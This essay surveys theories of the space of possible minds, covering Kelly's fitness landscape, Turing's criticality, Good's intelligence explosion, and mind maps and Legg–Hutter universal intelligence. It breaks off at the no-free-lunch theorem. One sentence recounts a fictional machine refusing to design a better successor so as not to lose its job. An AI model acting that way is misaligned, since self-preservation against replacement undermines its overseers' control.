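# Whether there are many kinds of mind, and which kinds can build their own successors

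## Where the question comes from and what its terms mean

Psychologists and biologists have long asked whether minds differ in kind or only in amount. The question of whether one mind can build a better one is newer and belongs mostly to computing. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, combined the two questions in *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*, a short essay on his website, The Technium. He suggested at the end that intelligence is probably many things rather than one, and that the kinds' differences in evolvability, roughly their capacity to keep improving over generations, will matter in the long run. He did not claim to know which kinds can produce a mind greater than themselves, or whether the human kind is one of them. The essay dates from September 2008, judging by the original web address printed beneath its translation in a Japanese selection of Kelly's work,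 *ケヴィン・ケリー著作選集 2* (2013).

### Kelly's argument

People who hope to build an artificial mind assume that the human mind is intelligent enough to make one. Kelly starts by doubting this. Being conscious does not prove that we have the wits to make consciousness. Nobody thinks that ants have reached that level, and chimpanzees are clever, but nobody expects a chimpanzee to make a mind smarter than a chimpanzee. So there seems to be a threshold somewhere above the chimpanzee, and people may be below it too. Kelly then sorts minds by what they can do about greater minds:

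1. a mind that can imagine a greater mind, or identify one;
2. a mind that can imagine a greater mind but cannot design it;
3. a mind that can design a greater mind;
4. a mind that can produce a greater mind, which then produces a greater one itself, and so on;
5. a mind that cannot design a greater mind but can create a platform on which one emerges.

These categories overlap, since a mind that can design a greater mind can presumably also imagine one. Kelly says that humans meet the first description and that it is unclear whether the second or the third fits them better.

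Kelly thought of the platform-builder later, in conversations with the historian of technology George Dyson. Such a mind cannot design even its own equal, but it can set up conditions in which a new mind evolves. Kelly and Dyson believed this was happening with the web and Google, where they saw an intelligence forming with no designer in charge. Kelly called it rather dimwitted but growing. One can doubt this example and still keep the category, because if the fourth or fifth generation of minds cannot design the next, it may still be able to build a system that produces it.

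Kelly first pictures a chain of minds building successors as a ladder with unevenly spaced rungs. A mind may build a successor one rung up, which may then face a wider gap and fail to cross it. One lineage (a chain or tree of ancestors and descendants) might climb four rungs and never reach the fifth, while another might climb without end or until it meets some final limit. A mind on this ladder can fail only because it is not intelligent enough to cross the next gap.

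He then drops the ladder, because he believes that intelligence grows in many dimensions, and uses an idea from biology called the *fitness landscape*. Each possible design is a point on a map, and the height of the ground at that point is how well the design does. For example, every possible cake recipe could be laid out across a floor, with similar recipes side by side and the floor higher where the cake is better. A baker who changes one ingredient by a spoonful, and keeps the change only if the cake improves, is walking uphill. Eventually she reaches a *local optimum*, a recipe that no small change will improve. There may be a far better cake elsewhere on the floor, but to reach it by small changes she would first have to accept worse ones.

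A rugged landscape has many such hilltops. Biologists have developed mathematics for these landscapes, but Kelly uses only the picture. Each point is a possible mind, and each hill is a type of intelligence. A mind may climb its hill until it is perfect for one kind of thinking, and that perfection then keeps it there. Reaching higher ground, he writes, is "not a matter of sheer power of intelligence, but of type". Minds that are less perfect at any one thing may be more nimble. Unlike on the ladder, where more intelligence always helps, more of the same type of intelligence can take a mind further up a hill that doesn't lead to higher ground.

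Kelly did not know how rugged the landscape of minds is. He wrote in 2008 that nobody had yet mapped even the intelligences of animals, and that there was no other self-conscious intelligence to map. The landscape might be smooth, or it might be so rugged that everything depends on the path a mind takes.

The baker is stuck because she moves by spoonfuls and accepts only improvements, which is roughly how natural selection works, but a designer need not move that way. This is a weakness in the picture. The philosopher David Pearce, who has the genetic redesign of human beings in mind, writes in *The Biointelligence Explosion* that intelligent agency can leap across gaps in the landscape that natural selection cannot cross. If so, a mind that designs its successor on purpose may escape a trap that holds an animal lineage. Kelly could answer that a designer leaps only to places it can conceive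 of, and that what it can conceive of depends on its type. That seems a fair answer, but it makes the obstacle a limit on the mind's imagination, which we can't estimate from a drawing of hills.

Height in Kelly's drawing is also a problem. It stands for how well a mind suits its own type of intelligence. But Kelly also speaks of a greater optimum on another hill, and that comparison requires a measure common to both hills. Without one, "a greater mind" means nothing until somebody specifies what it is greater at. One solution is to compare minds on a named set of tasks. Another is to require the greater mind to be better at everything, which is how the best-known earlier version of the argument begins.

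### Turing and Good

Two older texts contain much of Kelly's argument. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) was answering the objection that a machine can do only what we tell it to do, which goes back to Ada Lovelace's 1842 memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned by Charles Babbage. Turing compared an idea entering a mind with a neutron entering an atomic pile (a nuclear reactor). In a pile below the critical size, the disturbance dies away. In a large enough pile, it keeps increasing and very likely destroys the pile. He thought most human minds were "sub-critical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion are "super-critical", and in these one idea may grow into a whole theory. He thought animal minds were very definitely sub-critical, and then asked whether anyone could make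 a super-critical machine.

Turing did not write out the arithmetic. Suppose each idea leads to *r* further ideas on average. One idea from outside then leads to 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … ideas in all. If *r* is less than 1, the sum is 1/(1 − *r*), which is 10 ideas when *r* is 0.9 and 100 when *r* is 0.99. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Minds with *r* at 0.99 and 1.01 are almost the same in amount, but a train of thought ends in the first and never stops in the second. So a threshold can produce what looks like a difference in kind among minds on one scale.

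Turing was writing about ideas inside a single mind, and Kelly about minds that make other minds. Their reasoning has the same form, but evidence for one claim would not be evidence for the other. Turing did not claim to have evidence for his, and said his comparisons were better described as "recitations tending to produce belief" than as convincing arguments.

The same paper contains an early idea similar to Kelly's platform. Turing estimated that about sixty people, working at his own pace of about a thousand digits of program a day, would need fifty years to write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it. He did not expect the first child machine to be good, so an experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this process to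 evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as the mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it. This is a milder form of Pearce's point about leaping gaps. Turing's proposal also seems to blur Kelly's line between designing a mind and providing the conditions for one, since the experimenter does some of each.

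In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

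The first step of an explosion follows from the definition. Suppose that people build such a machine and that it is the best they can build. Since it surpasses them at designing machines, it can design a better one than itself. But an explosion also requires that the new machine improve on itself and that the gains not dwindle along the way, and neither condition is part of the definition.

Good's definition doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, because it requires superiority in every intellectual activity. A decathlete who beats another in all ten events is the better athlete under any scoring table. But elsewhere in the paper Good treated intelligence as an amount. He thought it fairly probable that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. On Kelly's landscape there is no reason to expect this, since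 the extra money might take the machine only a little further up the hill it is already on. No ultraintelligent machine existed by the end of the twentieth century, although Good had thought it more probable than not that one would.

Kelly's earlier essay *A Taxonomy of Minds*, a loose list of possible kinds, assumes that no mind can do everything perfectly and that a mind that is better in some dimensions is worse in others. Good's machine could still exist under this assumption if people fall some way short of the best compromises available, because it only has to be better than people at everything, not perfect. The trade-offs would then appear among the machines, since no single machine would be better than all the others at everything.

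### The other terms

Kelly uses his terms loosely, and more precise definitions make the evidence easier to weigh. A *mind type* is a class of minds that share an organisation and a profile of abilities, as opposed to a level on one scale. A sheepdog is better than its shepherd at following a scent but worse at planning the year, so the two are plausible examples of different types. A quick shepherd and a slow one are at different levels of the same type.

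A *successor* is a new mind, or a changed version of an old one, that an earlier mind helped to produce. A daughter is a successor to her parents. An exact copy is not a successor, so a second installation of a chess program does not count, but a version that the program helped to rewrite would. The definition includes changed versions because a mind might improve itself instead of building another. Good recalls a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that this would be no great obstacle, since the machine could keep acquiring new equipment and gradually improve itself beyond recognition.

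*Bootstrapping*, in the weak sense, is producing a successor more capable than oneself. In the strong sense, that successor can do the same in turn. Using a lathe to cut the parts for a more accurate lathe is an example of the weak sense. If the new lathe is then used to make a still more accurate one, the example is strong. The definition requires producing a successor but not designing it, so Kelly's platform-builder can qualify. Parents whose daughter turns out cleverer than they are would also qualify in the weak sense, by luck. The cases of interest are those in which the earlier mind's abilities account for the gain.

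*Evolvability* is the capacity of a lineage to produce variants that are both heritable and better. It is separate from how good the lineage's members are now. For example, one cook makes excellent soup by feel and never writes anything down, while another makes middling soup but changes one thing each time and records what worked. The second cook's soup is more evolvable because an improvement in one pot carries over to the next. Kelly speaks of the evolvability of intelligences as though it were a trait of the mind itself, but the example suggests it may also depend on things outside the mind, such as the notebook that gives the second cook much of her advantage.

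### Three claims in one question

Kelly's closing question can be separated into three claims, any one of which could be true without the other two. *Plurality* is the claim that there are many types of mind. *Differing evolvability* is the claim that lineages of some types can keep improving where others stall. *Differing power to bootstrap* is the claim that some types can produce a greater mind and others cannot. Kelly does not separate these claims, and his landscape makes them easy to conflate because a single drawing shows many hills, some easier to leave than others, and minds that do or do not get across.

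There could be a thousand types of mind, all equally evolvable and none able to build another. Evolvability could also vary in a world with a single type of mind, just as the two cooks have the same kind of mind but their soups improve at different rates. The power to bootstrap could vary on a single scale too, with only the minds above some level succeeding, as on Kelly's ladder and as Turing's pile would suggest.

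Evolvability and bootstrapping can also occur without each other. Natural selection can improve a lineage of animals over millions of years even though no animal in it designs anything. A mind might also design one greater successor that can neither design nor reproduce, and the lineage would stop there. Kelly suspects that the three go together in fact, and he may be right, but that would be a discovery about minds rather than a consequence of what the words mean.

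The claims need different evidence. Maps of possible minds address the claim of plurality, but they prove less than they seem to. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, equates minds with software and concludes that there are infinitely many of them. Infinitely many minds could still all lie on one line, as the whole numbers do. Living things give a firmer start. Hoffman (2015) points out in *Evolving AI* that the intelligences natural selection has already found set a lower bound on the variety that is possible. How high that bound is depends on whether animals really differ in type, which is a question for comparative biology and test scores. Test scores also bear on a later remark by Kelly, who wrote in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015) that human intelligence is a society of intelligences and fills only a small corner of what could exist. People's scores can count for or against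 the first part of that remark, but they can't measure how much of the possible range human intelligence fills. Mathematics can help show whether a single scale for all minds is even possible under a given definition of intelligence.

Testing a mind on one day can show how good it is, but almost nothing about how evolvable its lineage is. Measuring evolvability requires following lineages over many generations, so experiments on evolution are better evidence of it than any comparison of present abilities. Studying bootstrapping requires theory about whether a system can design something better than itself, and trials in which AI systems try to do so. Growth models have a narrower use, because they calculate what would follow from assumed rates of improvement, and those rates still have to be measured. The record of how people have produced new minds so far bears most directly on Kelly's doubt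 about his own species, provided that it shows how the makers worked, since a capable new mind could come from someone who designed it or from someone who built a platform and waited for one to emerge.

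## Attempts to map the possible kinds of mind

In his 1984 paper *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed that researchers describe the whole range of possible minds. As Yampolskiy summarises the paper, Sloman held that this space is neither a continuum nor a dichotomy, because it has many discontinuities. On a continuum, each system from the thermostat up to the person would have slightly more mind than the one below it, while a dichotomy would sort all systems into minds and mere mechanisms.

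Sloman wanted a survey of what different systems can do, and then an explanation of the results in terms of *virtual machines*. A virtual machine is a machine described by what its program does rather than by its parts, so a spreadsheet is the same virtual machine on two makes of computer. The survey would record that a parrot and a telephone can both repeat a sentence, and the explanation would show how differently they do it. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman adds that researchers need to understand the requirements that each sort of mind meets, which he calls its niche.

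Yampolskiy lists fifteen properties that Sloman used to divide the space of possible minds. Some concern the machinery, such as whether a system works serially or in parallel. Others concern abilities, such as whether it can model other systems, draw logical inferences, postpone a goal or have motives about its own motives. Only the complexity of a system's stored instructions is plainly a matter of degree. If the other fourteen were independent yes-or-no properties, they would give 2¹⁴, or 16,384, kinds of mind. But they are not independent, since a system can't have motives about its motives unless it has motives, and nobody has checked how many of the combinations could work. The count also depends on which properties are listed, since adding another yes-or-no property would double it even if the minds that exist stayed the same.

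Discontinuities can also occur on a single scale. The steps of a staircase are separate, but they all lie on one line. Colours, by contrast, vary in hue, brightness and saturation without any gaps. For minds to differ in type, their profiles of ability must differ, which takes more than one dimension. But without gaps, there is no natural border between one type and the next. Sloman's claim was about gaps, while Kelly's has mostly been about dimensions, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

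### Counting minds and drawing circles

Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many minds, starting from the premise that a mind is a program. A string of binary digits can represent any program, so each mind corresponds to a whole number. He then imagines a mind with a favourite number, *N*. Copying the mind and changing its favourite number to *N* + 1 produces a different mind, if knowing one different fact is enough to make a mind different. Repeating this forever gives infinitely many minds. In another version of the proof, he makes new minds by adding a pause of one nanosecond after every step of a mind's computation, then two nanoseconds, and so on.

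Neither proof shows that there is more than one type of mind. Two minds that differ only in their favourite number have the same organisation and the same abilities, and the minds with longer and longer pauses differ only in speed. The conclusion that there are infinitely many minds also depends on ignoring physical limits. Yampolskiy accepts that the physical limits of computation may limit the size of minds that actually run, and there are only finitely many programs up to any given size.

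Yampolskiy also describes a way to find every mind by going through the whole numbers in order and checking whether each one encodes a mind. But Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, rules out any general procedure for deciding non-trivial questions about what programs do, so we have no general way to find the minds in the enormous space of programs. Yampolskiy suggests putting an arbitrary time limit on the check, but this would miss any mind that takes longer than the limit to show itself.

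Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, draws the same space as a sphere in a diagram on the website Read the Sequences. All humans fit in a tiny dot inside it. Around the dot is an ellipse of transhuman minds, which may be much smarter than humans but are still recognisably people, and around that is a volume of posthuman minds, which transhuman minds might grow into. The rest of the sphere is the space of minds in general. Yudkowsky compares the term "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck, because it groups together things that have nothing in common except what they are not.

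Yudkowsky draws the human dot small because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ too much from one another. A child combines genes from two parents, and the parts have to work together. This is a good reason to think people are similar, but it doesn't show how much lies outside the dot. The drawing has no axes, so its distances have no units. In another version, which Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky puts the human circle inside a circle of all biological life, and the whole map inside a larger space of optimisation processes. That space includes natural selection, which is not a mind because it produces complex machinery without thinking. The regions changed because Yudkowsky was making a different point, not because anyone had discovered something about minds.

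Other maps use humans as the reference point. Yampolskiy reports J. Storrs Hall's six classes, which run from hypohuman to hyperhuman. Most are levels of ability, but "allohuman" minds are a different type, as capable as people but in different areas. *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) uses three nested definitions. *Immediate intelligence* is choosing the best action now, *cumulative intelligence* adds learning over a lifetime, and *full-spectrum intelligence* adds language, self-awareness, feelings, collaboration and other features of human intelligence. Real systems count as approximations to these ideals. Rosenbloom admits that the last list is somewhat ad hoc, and that we know very little about the space beyond the intelligences that exist now. His scheme has no obvious place for an ability that people lack altogether, though it can describe a mind that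 lacks something people have.

### Human-likeness and consciousness

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, compares entities by how closely they resemble humans and how much capacity for consciousness they have. People are high on both dimensions, so studying people can't reveal whether the two go together. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), Shanahan took Sloman's phrase and asked how consciousness is distributed through that space. He was inclined to think that human-level intelligence does not require consciousness. He calls the most interesting possible cases "conscious exotica", which are conscious entities extremely unlike anything in earthly biology.

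Consciousness and human-likeness each combine properties that can vary separately. Shanahan suggested in 2018 that an AI might be aware of its surroundings but feel no emotion and be incapable of suffering, so a single position for consciousness would hide an important difference. Human-likeness has the same problem with chatbots, which run on large language models that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of a text. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) describes their behaviour as very human-like on the surface but radically exotic underneath. The model plays a whole set of possible characters at once, and a user can rewind a conversation and take another branch. A chatbot's position on the human-likeness dimension therefore depends on whether the dimension measures behaviour or constitution.

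An entity's position on the consciousness axis can also change while the entity stays the same. Following Wittgenstein, Shanahan holds that words about consciousness have meaning only through what is public, such as bodies, brains and behaviour. He gives the example of octopuses, which the UK Parliament recognised as sentient in a 2022 law after a commissioned report claimed with high confidence that they satisfy seven of eight criteria for sentience. Octopuses had not changed, but people had learned more about them and had come to talk about them differently. Shanahan can easily accept this, but it is harder to accept for a reader who wants the map to record facts about octopuses that don't depend on how people speak.

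### Kelly against a single dimension

Kelly's 2007 taxonomy of minds, published in The Technium, has 29 entries and no axes. Kelly said the entries were in no order and might contradict each other. They differ in speed, material, size, memory, social organisation and the power to create greater minds. Kelly later based his bootstrapping types on the last of these. A single mind could fit several entries. For example, a half-human, half-machine mind could also be immortal. One entry is a mind that can rapidly move to a different part of the space of possible minds and so think differently. If such a mind is possible, it would not be stuck as the type it started as.

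In an April 2017 essay, Kelly argued against the single scale. He wrote that the ladder of evolution, though still a common notion, is unscientific, because every living species has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it. He thinks the ladder of intelligence should be dropped too. Nobody has a measurement that ranks an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel by intelligence. Squirrels can remember where they put several thousand acorns, which people can't do, and calculators beat people at arithmetic. He concluded that intelligence is a "combinatorial continuum", made of many modes of thinking that each vary by degree.

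A cheetah and a tortoise have equally long ancestries, but the cheetah is faster, so the comparison with evolution doesn't rule out a scale of intelligence. The squirrel is better evidence, because one such case refutes the claim that a higher mind is better than a lower one at everything. It does not refute the milder claim that abilities tend to rise and fall together, with some exceptions. Testing that claim requires scores from many minds on many tasks. The lack of an accepted measurement also doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. At the end of the essay, Kelly acknowledged that he could be wrong and that somebody might discover a universal metric for intelligence.

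He also argued, from the trade-offs he had already assumed in his taxonomy, that a general design can't outperform specialised ones. This is reasonable if the designs have the same resources, but it fails if the general one has far more. A modern phone, for example, does hundreds of things and still calculates faster than a pocket calculator from 1975.

Kelly and Yampolskiy disagree about whether the material of a mind matters. Yampolskiy treats minds as programs, so the same mind can run on a brain or a chip. Kelly argues that this equivalence holds only with unlimited time and memory, which real minds don't have. He expected a mind on silicon to think in an un-human way, and only something like human tissue to produce a very human-like thought process. The chatbots Shanahan describes hold very human-like conversations without such tissue. Kelly could still be right about the thought process,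 because two very different processes can produce the same sentence.

In The Technium's *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, Kelly tries to name the parts that make up minds. He asked ChatGPT for help, and it suggested 49 elements. The columns of the table are families such as perception, reasoning and learning, and the rows follow a cycle of thought from sensing at the top to reflecting at the bottom. Engineers can reproduce the red elements robustly and the orange ones with some support, while yellow marks elements where research is promising. Kelly suspects that many of the elements are less distinct than they appear in the table and that many others are missing, but he still believes the table shows how complex intelligence is.

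It is hard to see how the table could reveal this, because a chatbot that has learned from human writing will return the words people already use for thinking, and a long vocabulary does not prove that there are many independent parts. One of the families, "Safety", runs from estimating uncertainty to theory of mind, the ability to understand what others think. It looks like a concern of present-day AI engineers rather than a natural division of animal minds. The chemical comparison also works against Kelly in one respect. The real periodic table orders the elements by their number of protons, and hydrogen and gold still differ in kind. So minds could differ in kind even if a single number ordered them all.

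Chemistry offers a good standard for judging such maps. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev left blanks in his table and predicted the properties of the missing elements, and chemists found one of them, gallium, four years later. Kelly accepts that a theory of intelligence should make predictions that can fail, but says it first needs most of the elements of intelligence, and his own table is a long way from that.

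### Three cognition spaces

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed of these maps. It begins with a dispute over whether cognition forms a continuum or divides into kinds. On the continuum view, a bacterium swimming towards food, an animal seeing and a person reasoning differ mainly in degree and organisation, because even simple systems have rudimentary feedback, learning and information processing. On the opposing view, cognition requires something specific, such as a nervous system or the use of symbols, and a looser definition would count almost any responsive system as cognitive. Researchers in a field called diverse intelligence treat the question as one for experiment, applying the tools of behavioural science to an unfamiliar system to see whether those tools help.

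Solé and colleagues try to avoid the dispute by defining cognition broadly, as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information. They then place known systems in three *morphospaces*, a biologists' term for spaces of possible forms. If the systems cluster with empty regions between them, that pattern needs explaining whichever definition one prefers.

| Space | Axes | Some of its occupants |
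|---|---|---|
| Basal cognition, mostly without neurons | spatial, computational and developmental complexity | bacteria, slime mould, organoids, the immune system |
| Neural cognition | agency, computational complexity, interaction between agents | insect colonies, bird flocks, people, robots |
| Human–AI pairs | AI complexity, human feedback control, depth of exchange | people with chatbots, assistants or brain–computer interfaces |

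The basal space contains natural systems, such as single cells, and engineered ones, such as *xenobots*, small moving bodies that researchers build from animal cells. It also includes *organoids*, clumps of cells that organise themselves to resemble parts of an organ. A few systems with neurons, including a nematode worm, mark its boundary. The slime mould *Physarum* shows that it can be hard to give an organism a single position. It spreads irregularly on an open surface, but in a maze, or on a network of channels with food at certain points, it finds short routes between the food sources. Solé and colleagues model this as a flow that minimises the sum of ½(*L*/*D*)*Q*² over all the tubes, where *Q* is the flow through a tube, *L* its length and *D* its conductivity. Long tubes add more to the sum, and tubes add less when the mould reinforces them. The route comes from the mould's growth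 together with walls that an experimenter built, not from a calculation inside the mould. The ability therefore belongs to the mould and maze together, and the same mould would occupy a different position without the maze.

In the neural space, social insects such as ants combine simple individuals with dense interaction. Individual honeybees learn more and fall in the middle of the agency axis, and people are at the high end. Artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency, with a large gap between them and living things. Hybrids, such as robots controlled by living neurons, are attempts to fill that gap.

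How one reads the gap depends on the meaning of *agency*, which Solé and colleagues define as a system's capacity to regulate its dealings with the environment so as to keep itself in existence. Their formula starts with *V*, which measures how far the system is from breaking down. For a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, they add up the expected value of *V* over a period *T*:

*J*(π) = E[∫₀ᵀ *V* dt]

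Agency is then |∂*J*/∂π|, or how much this total changes when the policy changes. An animal that dies if it chooses badly has high agency, while a program that anyone can pause, copy and restart has little.

The gap therefore follows largely from the definition, since engineers build most machines so that their survival doesn't depend on their own choices. By the same formula, a wolf has less agency in a zoo, where it is fed whatever it does, than in a forest. A simple robot would gain agency, but not intelligence, if its owner would destroy it for failing to find its charger. Solé and colleagues make a stronger point when they note that organisms continually replace their own parts while remaining the same individual, which no machine comes close to doing. This real difference in organisation would be better evidence for separate kinds than the agency axis is.

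The third space plots relationships between people and machines instead of minds. *Instrumental* hybrids, such as a person with a robot vacuum cleaner, leave decisions to the person. In *co-operative* hybrids, such as a person working with a language model, both sides contribute complex abilities. In *integrated* hybrids, the person and the machine share perception and decision-making, as they might through future brain–computer interfaces. The person stays in control in some integrated hybrids, but in the *humanbot* the person has become too dependent on the AI to correct it.

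The paper is inconsistent about the axes of this space. The text lists human feedback control as one axis, but the figure's caption lists human cognitive complexity instead. The difference matters because Solé and colleagues say that a humanbot need not involve a person of low cognitive capacity. On the caption's axes, a clever person who controls the AI and an equally clever person under its control could be at the same point.

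### What an empty region can mean

Solé and colleagues say that the empty regions are not accidental and reflect evolutionary contingencies, physical constraints and design limitations. But an evolutionary contingency is an accident in the ordinary sense, so the claim is weaker than it sounds. The three causes also have different consequences for Kelly's question. If a region is empty only because minds of that kind never evolved, anyone with the ability could build them. If engineers don't yet know how to build them, they may learn later. Only a physical constraint would leave a permanent gap between kinds of mind.

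They interpret the empty regions differently in each space and don't assign each region to a single cause. They say that the gaps in the basal space don't indicate impossible forms of cognition, because evolution explores a narrow set of designs and laboratories favour familiar materials. For the neural space, they put more weight on what engineers have failed to build, and leave open whether machines that never grow and develop can match the complexity of living things. In discussing all three spaces, they also refer to deep constraints and trade-offs. The clearest example of a gap that did not reflect a law of nature is in the human–AI space, where the region of complex AI and rich conversation was largely empty until large language models filled it.

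Solé and colleagues also state that their spaces are not metric, meaning that positions show order but not distance, just as a podium shows who won a race but not by how much. The size of a gap therefore depends on how the axes are drawn, which the data don't determine. The gaps also depend on which systems the researchers chose to include, and adding just one could put an occupant in an empty region. They expect hybrids to fill some of these regions, but unlike Mendeleev, they do not predict what properties the missing systems will have.

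The same caution applies to maps that place minds on a continuum. Noema's *The Space Of Possible Minds* presents humans and today's AIs as two data points on a spectrum of intelligent beings. Any two points lie on a line, so two examples can't show whether other minds would lie on it too.

More examples would help only if somebody measured the same abilities in all of them. Height, arm length and shoe size give a space with three axes, but most people fall near one line through it, from small to large. Minds might also fall near one line in a space with hundreds of axes. The number of possible designs doesn't show how many kinds of mind there are either, because most possible programs do nothing useful, and the capable ones may be close together. Kelly himself expected some traits of human thinking to be as common among minds as bilateral symmetry is in biology. If capable minds have to share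 enough such traits, they could all be of one type, occupying one small region of a very large space.

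## Mathematical arguments for and against a single scale

A chess program, a squirrel and a person can't take the same exam, so they are hard to put on one scale. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) avoided choosing an exam by including every exam that a computer could set. They reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and identified the common core as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula that assigns a number to every possible agent.

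### Universal intelligence

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is whatever responds to them. After each action, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. For example, a player might guess how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and win the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, guessing one head wins half the time, while guessing either of the other numbers, none or two, wins only a quarter of the time. With biased coins, another guess may be better, and a good agent will notice the bias and switch. Almost any game, puzzle or job can be described this way.

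Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K*(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards in these environments, each weighted by 2 to the power of −*K*(μ). Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and an 11-bit one has a weight of 1/2,048.

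The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

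The formula gives IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low score, because Deep Blue can do nothing in other environments and chess has only a small weight. A trivial program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward, scores highest, but no computer can run it. Legg and Hutter didn't know where people would rank, but thought people might score no higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

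Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. One could estimate an agent's score by testing it in a large sample of randomly generated environments, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) addresses how to build a practical test. The formula ranks an octopus and a squirrel in principle, so Kelly's complaint that nobody has a measurement for ranking them now applies only in practice.

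The octopus and the squirrel may still differ in more than their amount of intelligence, just as two pupils with the same average mark may be good at different subjects. The formula also leaves out how an agent works. Legg and Hutter accept that an enormous table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough. Speed doesn't affect the score either, because the environment waits for the agent's next action, so Yampolskiy's minds with longer and longer pauses would all get the same score. Because Υ ignores how a mind is organised and reduces its abilities to a single total, it can't show whether two minds are of different types.

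### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A description of chess might take a few bits in a language with a built-in command for chess, and thousands in another. To make the lengths definite, one has to choose a *reference machine*, a particular general-purpose computer that runs the programs.

A simple example shows how this choice can affect the ranking. Suppose there are only two environments, with descriptions of 2 bits and 4 bits. Their weights are then 1/4 and 1/16. Agent P scores 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, while agent Q scores 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

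- P: 0.9/4 + 0.1/16 = 0.231
- Q: 0.1/4 + 0.9/16 = 0.081

P scores much higher than Q. On another reference machine, the first environment might take 4 bits and the second 2. Q would then score 0.231 and P 0.081, although neither agent has changed.

Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by first running a translator program, so changing the machine adds at most the length of the translator to any description. This is why mathematicians often treat Kolmogorov complexity as nearly independent of the machine. But each extra bit of length halves the weight. A 2-bit difference each way was enough to reverse the result in the toy case. A 10-bit translator allows the weights to change by a factor of up to about a thousand, and a 100-bit translator by up to about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to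 be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines were all simple.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. It considers AIXI, which is supposed to be the most intelligent agent possible, and describes an environment that gives no reward ever again after AIXI's first action, but full reward forever after any other. On a reference machine that gives this environment almost all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0, while another agent can score close to 1. By similar reasoning, any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, comes close to the top score on some reference machine.

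A bad machine can also damage AIXI itself, since AIXI's beliefs depend on the same weights. Leike and Hutter give the example of a "dogmatic" set of weights, under which AIXI predicts that departing from some arbitrary routine will lead to hell, meaning no reward forever. As long as the routine yields a little reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never discovers that the prediction is false. This AIXI can score near the bottom when a more ordinary machine is used for scoring.

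Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are contrived. Their results show that the choice of machine can reverse the ranking, but not that switching between two sensible machines would change how a person ranks against a chess program. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a sensible machine. One could require a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by looking for machines that other machines can imitate easily. His method needed a certain probability distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists.

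Leike and Hutter prove that we can't rank agents without weights by calling one more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. If agent A does better than agent B in some environment, the two must act differently at some point. Another computable environment leads them to that point, then rewards B's choice forever and punishes A's, so A does worse than B there. It also follows that if two agents ever get different scores, some weights put the first ahead and others put the second ahead. Good compared his ultraintelligent machine with people in this way, and his definition avoids this result only because his list of activities is limited to what people do.

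### No free lunch

A better-known theorem seems to rule out general intelligence altogether. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied algorithms that search for the best point in a space by trying one point after another. The space is finite and so is the set of values a point can have. A problem *f* is any assignment of values to points. The theorem is that for any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂,

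Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

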